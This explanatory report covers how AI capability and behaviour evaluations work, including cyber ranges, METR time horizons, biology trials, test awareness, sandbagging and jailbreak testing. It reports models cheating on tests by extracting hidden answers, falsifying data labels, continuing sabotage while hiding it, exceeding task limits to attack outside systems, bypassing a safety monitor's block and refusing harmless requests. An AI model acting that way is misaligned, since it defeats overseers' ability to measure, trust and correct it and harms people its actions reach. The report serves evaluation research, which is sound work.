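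AISI deliberately limits tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the best models would succeed too often for it to calculate a trend. It acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do. On its ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would still improve with more. Newer models gain the most from a bigger token budget, so a fixed budget understates their abilities the most. That's acceptable for plotting a trend but a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model, since a determined attacker can buy more tokens.

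Results can also differ between snapshots of the same model. A later version of Mythos Preview that AISI received finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. But the later version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had finished before. A developer that tests an early snapshot and releases a later one may therefore be releasing a stronger model than the one it tested.

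### A break-in at a simulated company

In November 2026 AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI also tested two older OpenAI models. All three ran with their cyber safeguards switched off and without internet access. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

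| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models went beyond known techniques. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

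The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which leaves little doubt that it can usually attack this network successfully. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all the runs attacked the same one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are not conclusive either, since AISI accepts that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

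The range was in some ways easier to attack than a real company's network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits AISI gives. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they were roughly in the position of an attacker with a foothold. The network was smaller than most, with no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

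The absence of defenders matters because another evaluation suggests that GPT-6 Astra is relatively weak at evading detection. The security firm Irregular tested the model on a collection of separate cyber challenges, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

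AISI, by contrast, thinks its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, which refers to hardened targets. The two evaluators probably mean different things by "hardened". The Zero Energy network followed many good defensive practices, but nobody was on duty.

### How to measure a time horizon

AISI's ranges test whether a model can do one difficult job. METR's time horizon combines results from many tasks into a single number for comparing models. This horizon is usually the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for 80% reliability.

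METR first collects tasks of very different lengths. Its original set covered software and research problems that take a person anywhere from one second to 16 hours. METR then has skilled people attempt the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. If no one has completed a task, METR estimates how long it would take a person.

Next the model attempts every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Short tasks usually produce many successes and long tasks few. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, to the success rates against the logarithm of task length. The logarithm makes the step from one hour to two count the same as the step from eight to sixteen. One way to write the curve is

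P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives exactly one half. For a made-up model with h = 8 hours and β = 0.7, the curve looks like this.

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Predicted success |
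|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. Someone who says such a model can do "a day's work" is therefore describing tasks that it is expected to fail about half the time.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's creators, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. It doesn't mean the model works for that long before failing, and the model may finish such a task in minutes. The tasks come almost entirely from software and AI research, so the figure doesn't apply to all work that takes a person five hours.

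Several people have checked how much the numbers depend on METR's choices, and the trend holds up well. When METR moved to a revised set of tasks in January 2026, the long-run doubling time remained 196 days, or about seven months, although progress in the last few years has been faster. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to the calculation, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

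Estimates of individual models' horizons are less certain. In the same analysis, accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises the estimates by 28–47%, because successful attempts alone understate how hard those tasks were. But random errors in the task lengths probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models. A correction METR tried in March 2026 might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

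Time horizons can also double at a constant rate while AI progress is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with fairly little improvement, but needed much more for the next tenfold increase, to five hours.

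### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended almost entirely on how it scored cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. In one case the model hid code in an intermediate submission that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

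| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how the estimate can move so far. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at about ten hours. Now suppose the model cheated in some of the 16-hour attempts, and counting those as successes raises the 16-hour rate to 75%. The curve then falls more gently and doesn't reach 50% until about 256 hours, an estimate that requires extending the curve to sixteen times the length of the longest task.

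METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, when it may have found an easier way. Counting it as success treats stealing the answer as equal to working it out, and it puts the estimate far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. Dropping the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a different tester might have found a different amount of cheating.

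The model's cheating is also evidence about how it behaves, but the immediate problem for a capability test is that undetected cheating makes the model look more capable than it is. Weak elicitation has the opposite effect, so the test can err in either direction.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This is a reasonable judgement, but it is far from an independent measurement.

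### METR's harder tasks

In its progress report for February 2026, METR noted that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken its human contractors eight hours or less, and that it needed longer ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from a new set of tasks. On those with checkable answers, the best public models reach a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. METR now estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

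The new set also includes tasks that no program can grade. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models assessed philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving on such work too, but a horizon of 27 hours on checkable problems is a poor guide to how well they do it.

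This distinction matters for the worry that AI will speed up its own development. Developers can train models intensively on problems whose answers a computer can verify, which include much of AI engineering but not choosing which question to study. A model that is excellent at engineering and mediocre at choosing questions might still speed up research a great deal, but it would need people to direct it.

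METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release that month and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It relied mostly on an exercise called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, together with a questionnaire and an interview in which Anthropic supplied information, rather than on a time horizon. The exercise is named after a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

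### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, the question is whether a person with little training achieves more with an AI model than without one. By early 2025, the results of written tests looked alarming. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR post (2026) by a researcher who helped run the trial. But nobody knew what those results meant for a beginner doing laboratory work.

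Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised controlled trial with the research group Active Site from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best models then available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work through a series of harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose a favourable measure afterwards.

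On the main measure, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the whole series of core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few for the trial to rule out an effect large enough to matter. A standard calculation puts the true difference between about nine percentage points in favour of the internet group and six in favour of the AI group. A six-point advantage for AI would nearly double the number of novices who finish. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

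Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of the 17 smaller steps, though the overall trend was not statistically significant. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people attempted all the steps and a few talented participants in one group could improve many of the results at once. The results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices some help but did not transform what they could do.

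A second trial, published the same month, found a large effect on biology problems that novices could solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI models outperformed those with only the internet, and even experts. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an essay comparing the two trials, considers them the most rigorous attempts so far to replace theory with evidence on this question. Together, the trials suggest that AI had already removed much of the knowledge barrier but left the practical one largely in place. That would explain why scores on written tests rose so far ahead of results in the lab.

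Neither result is conclusive for current models. Active Site's participants used models from mid-2025, and several stronger generations have appeared since. The trial also tested only novices. A trained biologist who has good laboratory skills but lacks one piece of specialised knowledge might gain far more, which a trial of novices cannot measure.

### When tests become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score so well that it can no longer distinguish between them. It still shows that a model has the ability being tested, but not how much more the model can do.

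Models have quickly saturated cybersecurity tests. In 2023, they succeeded on under 9% of apprentice-level tasks, according to the UK government. No model completed an expert-level task until 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. The Zero Energy test was supposed to stay difficult for longer, but a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

Capability estimates become imprecise even before scores reach 100%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this uncertainty to a shortage of very long tasks and to rough estimates of how long many of them take humans. AISI has the same difficulty, with only six tasks of eight hours or more.

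Longer tasks are the natural remedy, but they require more expert time. Timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist work, not counting failed attempts. The new set is also useful only briefly. If its longest tasks are eight times the current horizon and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models catch up in about eleven months.

Testers can learn more from each task by making the conditions harder. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges. It will also run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold, to measure breaking in separately from moving around inside. A token limit keeps an old test usable for comparisons but understates what models can do. METR's human-graded tasks avoid the ceiling for now, but scarce experts must score every answer.

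When an outside evaluator's tests saturate, it also has to rely more on information from the developer. METR did this with GPT-5.6 Sol and again with Mythos 5.2, using the developers' scores and answers to fill gaps in its own measurements. An outside check is worth paying for largely because it doesn't depend on the developer's word, so saturation makes the check less valuable even if the evaluator's conclusions remain correct.

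### Whether scores predict real harm

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. A time horizon could be accurate for METR's tasks and still mislead someone who reads it as a forecast of what AI can do in an ordinary job. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large part of the knowledge workforce.

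Tests on real work suggest that benchmark scores often overstate practical ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the two models that roughly tie at the top of Epoch's benchmark index were 17 points apart in quality.

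Using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, the time horizons people derive from general benchmark scores and METR's trend are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because Naam compares the companies' figures with extrapolated horizons, not METR's direct measurements, but a factor of 30 is hard to explain by extrapolation alone. Most tests leave out the vague goals, missing information and need to consult colleagues that come with real tasks.

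Capability tests don't always exaggerate danger, because an attacker doesn't need work that meets an employer's standard. Someone who can attack a thousand companies for $168 each can accept a high failure rate that a firm hiring an assistant could not. The low evasion scores matter less to a criminal who wants to steal files in an afternoon than to a government that wants to stay hidden for a year. How well a score predicts harm therefore depends on the threat scenario as much as on the test.

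Fithian suggests publishing diagnostic plots with every time horizon, so that readers can see whether the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI across the range measured. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to other areas, such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though with less reliable data.

The most direct remedy is to check cheap written tests against expensive laboratory trials. The Active Site trial showed that a model could outscore most virologists on written tests yet provide little help that the trial could detect in a laboratory. More written questions would not have revealed this. But the trial took a summer to run and about six months more to publish, by which time its models were out of date, so trials like it are too slow for deciding whether to release a particular model. Repeating them every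 year or so could still show how far to trust the faster tests used for those decisions.

### From a measured ability to a catastrophe

Capability experiments are most useful when they show that a particular obstacle has gone. After Zero Energy, nobody can reasonably argue that a lack of skilled labour protects a network of that kind from someone with an unrestricted model and a few hundred dollars. The biology trials did not show that an obstacle had gone, and whether today's models remove one is still unknown.

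A catastrophe usually has several obstacles in its way, and the danger of removing one depends on the others. Suppose an attack needs four independent steps, and an amateur has a 10% chance at each. The attack succeeds one time in 10,000. If a model makes the fourth step certain, the chance rises to one in 1,000. But if the attacker already has a 90% chance at each of the first three steps and a 10% chance at the fourth, the same model, with the same test score, raises the chance of success from about 7% to 73%.

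A capability test can measure the change in one step, which is tenfold in both cases. Estimating the other three steps requires knowledge of attackers, materials and defences, and intelligence agencies and weapons specialists hold much of that knowledge.

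## Experiments that test behaviour and safeguards

A dangerous ability causes harm only if someone gets past the model's safeguards or the model misuses the ability unprompted. Behaviour tests are harder to interpret than capability tests because in them the hoped-for result is that nothing happens.

### How a behaviour test works

Testers choose a kind of misconduct, such as sabotage or lying about results, and build a situation where it would benefit the model. They might give the model a task it can't finish honestly, along with a forbidden shortcut and no sign that anyone is watching. They run the situation hundreds or thousands of times, since a model can act differently on each attempt, and count the runs that contain misconduct. Someone also has to read the transcripts, because a count doesn't show whether the model misread a rule or understood it and broke it anyway.

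AISI designed one such test for GPT-6 Astra, based on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software projects. The model gets a cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts have failed to solve. Internet access appears to have been left on by accident, so the model could attack outside projects unrelated to its assignment. Other language models simulate the network and everything on it, so no real system is at risk.

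OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the model attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%). The instructions in those runs didn't mention whether the internet was off limits. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500.

Most of the misconduct therefore came from treating silence as permission, which a developer can partly fix with clearer instructions. The last two cases are more worrying because the model went ahead despite the clearer rule. In a set of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra's written reasoning covered the limits of the task every time, yet Astra still often exceeded them, which doesn't suggest simple carelessness. It frequently asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

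### Results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and Astra in September. Astra did much better on most of the behaviour tests run on both models. Apollo Research ran the last test in this table and OpenAI ran the others.

| Misconduct | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted service outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
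| Retrying or bypassing an action that a safety monitor had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Causing unintended outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifying data labels | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 |

The planted service is a honeypot, a tempting target that exists only to test whether the model will attack it. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a public hacking benchmark and hid a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test system, where it was easier to reach. Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in more than half of its runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI built this test after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and the same benchmark. OpenAI says it didn't create training exercises to match the test, although its training penalises cheating in general.

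Apollo had the models label data in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Sol falsified far more often than Astra, and chance can't explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the falsification rate runs from about 27% to 46% for Sol and from 0.10% to 0.27% for Astra. In another version, the instructions explained how inaccurate labels would harm welfare, and Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. The falsification seems to have depended on what the model was told about the consequences.

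AISI separately tested whether Sol would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI confirmed no cases in which the model started sabotage by itself. In a second version, AISI placed the model in a project where sabotage had already begun. Sol actively continued it in about 1% of runs, the same as GPT-5.5. In 76% of those cases, Sol mentioned the sabotage in its reasoning but not in its messages to the user. AISI found no unprompted sabotage by Astra in the same research setting, although Astra had attacked outside software in 12% of a different set of runs. Each test measures a model's behaviour in a particular situation, so no single result establishes the model's general level of honesty.

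### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can distort all of these numbers, and it can even reverse a comparison between two models.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses but recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Testers will see it misbehave in 0.1% of runs. If a later model misbehaves in 2% of real uses but recognises 99% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.02% of runs, a fifth of the earlier rate, even though misbehaviour in real use has doubled.

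Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks about it. Apollo did this with Sol and found that it voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI warns that the lower rate may only mean the awareness has become less visible. Apollo also found that Sol often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly. In one assessment of deliberate underperformance, it was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. A wrong guess can still distort the result, since the model may adjust its behaviour to the test it thinks it is taking.

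Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 scored 27.7% at the high setting but had scored 43% in the earlier round, so the two rounds aren't comparable and don't show that awareness rose from 16% in Sol to 41% in Astra. Apollo had three days for its testing. It told OpenAI that, given the short time and the high rate of awareness, low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

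Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's hacking simulation, Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was fake and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded they weren't real, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then acted outside their task. A model that justifies misconduct by calling the situation a test is dangerous if it sometimes says this about real situations. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this when OpenAI published the results.

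OpenAI tries to separate a model's awareness of being tested from the effects of that awareness. A second model reads the reasoning in runs that ended well and judges whether the good behaviour seems to follow from thoughts about grading or monitoring. OpenAI calls such cases "oversight gaming". This is more useful than counting every mention of a test, but it relies on the second model's interpretation and can't establish what caused the behaviour. It also misses anything the tested model doesn't write down.

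### Tests built from real work

The other approach is to make tests that are harder to recognise. OpenAI does this by replaying coding tasks that its employees gave to earlier models. It keeps each conversation up to the last step and has the new model produce that step. A language model simulates the responses of the software tools. Since the task and the conversation are real, they contain fewer of the oddities that reveal that a scenario is invented.

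OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks to test Astra and graded the results by severity. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. Astra received 34 flags at this level or above (0.063%), and Sol received 73 on the same tasks (0.135%). Both rates are low, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Astra did worse than Sol in one category, searching for passwords and other credentials.

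The replays imitate the original work well but imperfectly. Astra voiced awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI dropped every task where either model had voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, which is some of the best evidence that the improvement is real. The method also has a modest track record. It predicted more severe misconduct from Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then saw a rise of similar size when employees used Sol. But OpenAI can't learn much from it about situations that employees never put a model in, which probably include most routes to a catastrophe.

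Realism can also make a test dangerous. AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests, because real attackers have it. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before it resumed most of its work around the start of October. Testers who cut off internet access have to simulate it, which gives the model more chances to notice that the environment isn't real.

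### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose awareness isn't a problem, and a model behaves perfectly in 300 runs. Its true rate of misconduct could still be well above zero. If the model misbehaves with probability p on each run, the chance of a clean record over n runs is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

The convention is to reject any rate p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. For 300 clean runs, that means rejecting rates above about 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

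| Runs without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The third row matches Apollo's 20,000 clean runs with Astra, a large number for a behaviour test. A rate of 150 cases in a million may be tolerable if the misconduct is a false data label, but even one in a million may be too many if it is an attempt to disable security at a power company. Testing for a rate that low would take about three million realistic runs, and nobody does that many before a release.

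A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 uses will pass a 300-run test 97% of the time, but it will misbehave about 100 times in its first million uses.

Even the 1% limit depends on assumptions that behaviour tests rarely meet:

- **The runs have to resemble real use.** If the 300 runs are ten situations repeated 30 times each, testers have learned a lot about ten situations. Suppose they drew the ten at random from everything users might do, and the model behaved well in all of them. It could still misbehave in up to 26% of other situations.
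- **The model has to behave as it would outside a test.** If it recognises half of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those, only 150 runs carry any information, and the limit rises to 2%.
- **The grader has to catch the misconduct.** A grader that misses half the cases also doubles the limit, so with both problems it is about 4%.

The real use also has to stay the same after release, which it doesn't when customers connect the model to new tools.

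Testers need other evidence to conclude that the rate is far below 1%. They can use the record of earlier models, if the developer trained the new model in much the same way and has monitored how the earlier ones behaved in use. They can also extrapolate from minor misconduct, which is common enough to count.

In OpenAI's replays, the estimated rate of level-4 cases depends heavily on the extrapolation used. Astra received low-severity flags in 13.62% of tasks and level-3 flags in 0.063%, or about one level-3 flag for every 217 low-severity ones. There were no level-4 cases in 54,218 tasks, so a simple calculation allows a level-4 rate of up to 55 in a million. If level-4 cases were as rare compared with level-3 cases as those are compared with low-severity ones, the estimate would be about 3 in a million.

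But there's no good reason to expect the same ratio at the next step. OpenAI reserves level 4 for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, whereas most lower-level flags come from overeager work and loose reading of instructions. A model could become less careless without becoming less likely to pursue a misaligned plan, so the reliability of the extrapolation depends on the theory that connects carelessness to such plans.

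### Why a sharp fall in misconduct can be worrying

In June 2026, METR argued that Sol's cheating on tests and concealment of misbehaviour were somewhat reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch worse problems, because Sol had been fairly open about them. If the company's monitoring could detect everyday cheating, and the model wrote about it openly, then a more serious tendency such as systematic power-seeking would probably have shown up too. METR gave OpenAI some of the credit for not penalising what the model writes in its reasoning, since that would teach it to hide its intentions.

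METR added that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. There was some basis for this concern, since the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

Astra came out about ten weeks later with much less visible misconduct. Either better training or better concealment would produce that result, so the clean tests can't be used to tell which explanation is right. If both explanations predicted the clean tests equally well, someone who gave concealment a 5% chance beforehand should still give it about 5% afterwards.

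Other evidence favours a real improvement. Astra still ignored warnings in 19% of OpenAI's runs and attacked outside projects in 12% of AISI's, and a model carefully hiding its misconduct from testers would presumably have hidden that as well. Severe flags also fell on replayed work, including work where neither model voiced any suspicion.

However, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less revealing than Sol's, so a lack of incriminating remarks is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for Sol. Misconduct fell from 55.4% to zero in the honeypot test, an artificial setting, but only by about half on real work. This difference could arise if part of the improvement came from Astra recognising tests. It seems at least as likely that flagrant rule-breaking is easier to train away than overeagerness. Astra is probably better behaved than Sol in ordinary use, but these tests provide little evidence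 about whether it would misbehave when the stakes were high and it expected to get away with it.

METR counts misconduct against a model, but it is also concerned by sudden improvements in behaviour that nobody can explain. A developer can still answer that concern by showing what changed in training and letting outsiders look for signs of concealment. METR thinks this requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test doesn't provide.

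### Hidden ability

Concealment is also a problem for capability tests, because models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The UK AI Security Institute found that some models can do this when testers tell them to, and OpenAI found that Astra can do it without its monitors noticing.

So far there is little sign that models deliberately underperform without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its own past tests and found none in which a model stated an intention to underperform in its reasoning. By the same calculation as before, that puts the upper limit on the rate at about 0.11%, but only for underperformance that a model puts into words. Sol's accuracy didn't drop when Apollo gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly.

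Testers can look for hidden ability by reading a model's output or by examining its internal activity. The institute had good results from examining internal activity in small models, but both methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. A deliberate failure looks much like a genuine mistake, and models make more mistakes when the work is hard. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

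### How testers attack safeguards

OpenAI used its own automated attack programs, four private testing organisations and AISI to test GPT-5.6's safeguards. The private testers had access for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. The attack programs used over 700,000 hours of computing time on a standard AI chip.

OpenAI let outside testers see which filter had flagged a request and read the reasoning of the model that decides whether to block it, information a real attacker wouldn't have. With that help, testers can find weak points in weeks, while attackers might need much longer.

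OpenAI and its testers mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without changes. One bad answer doesn't count as a serious break, because an attack on a company's network can take hundreds of exchanges with a model, and an attacker who needed a new trick for each one would soon give up. To count, a jailbreak also has to leave the model's abilities intact, because some jailbreaks degrade a model's answers so badly that they are useless.

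OpenAI tested its strongest automated jailbreak by having the model attempt a set of hacking tasks. The model solved 83.6% of them without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it when the filters were off, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With the filters on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened its protections, the same attack's success rate fell to 0%.

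That zero applies to one attack. Retesting a repair shows that the old method no longer works, but an attacker who finds it blocked will try something else. For example, AISI tested GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in several rounds, with OpenAI making repairs in between, and found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one that AISI reported before launch, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

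OpenAI went further in retesting Astra. It replayed known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them and searched for new ones. The known jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on its benchmark. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. The four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is encouraging, but given the previous model's record, it seems wise to wait and see what a team with AISI's skills can do with enough time.

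Average success rates can mislead because attackers choose their methods and can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. The security firm Gray Swan therefore reports results over repeated attempts. In its test of malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeded was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

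Tighter safeguards also block more legitimate requests. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. Astra also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. A test that measured only correct refusals would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

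Testers nearly always get past a system's safeguards eventually, so it is more useful to measure how long they take. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made the earlier system give prohibited biology answers. The later system took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

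Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Safeguards also differ widely between companies, and the institute could break some recent systems with basic, widely available jailbreaks.

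Across the models in a public competition, the institute found almost no correlation between general ability and resistance to attack. Resistance depended instead on how much work the developer had put into its defences. This is mildly good news for a donor because it means that work on defences produces results, although the developer has to do most of it.

Seven hours is still only a working day for one expert. A novice would need far longer to find a universal jailbreak, but can use one that someone else has shared. Making jailbreaks harder to find helps most when the developer also watches for suspicious accounts and fixes new weaknesses quickly, so that each jailbreak works only briefly.

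None of this protects a model whose files anyone can download, since users can easily remove its refusals and switch off its filters. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading closed models allow time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available. At the end of 2025, it estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

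## What the checks changed in actual releases, and what rules require

A test result lowers risk only if it changes what somebody does. Such changes are hard to identify in real releases because no company releases the same model both with and without a check. Any judgement about what a check changed therefore depends on the timing of events, the company's own account and its treatment of similar models. Companies also choose what to disclose, and they gain more from announcing that they fixed a flaw quickly than from announcing that they decided to leave one unfixed.

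### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024

In autumn 2024 the American and British government institutes ran their first joint test of an unreleased model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and found that publicly known jailbreaks got past most of the safeguards they tested. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their results in November.

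There is no sign that the finding delayed the release. A delay may not have been necessary, because no model had yet completed an expert-level cyber task and a jailbreak gave an attacker much less than it would today. Without the test, Anthropic would almost certainly have released the same model at about the same time.

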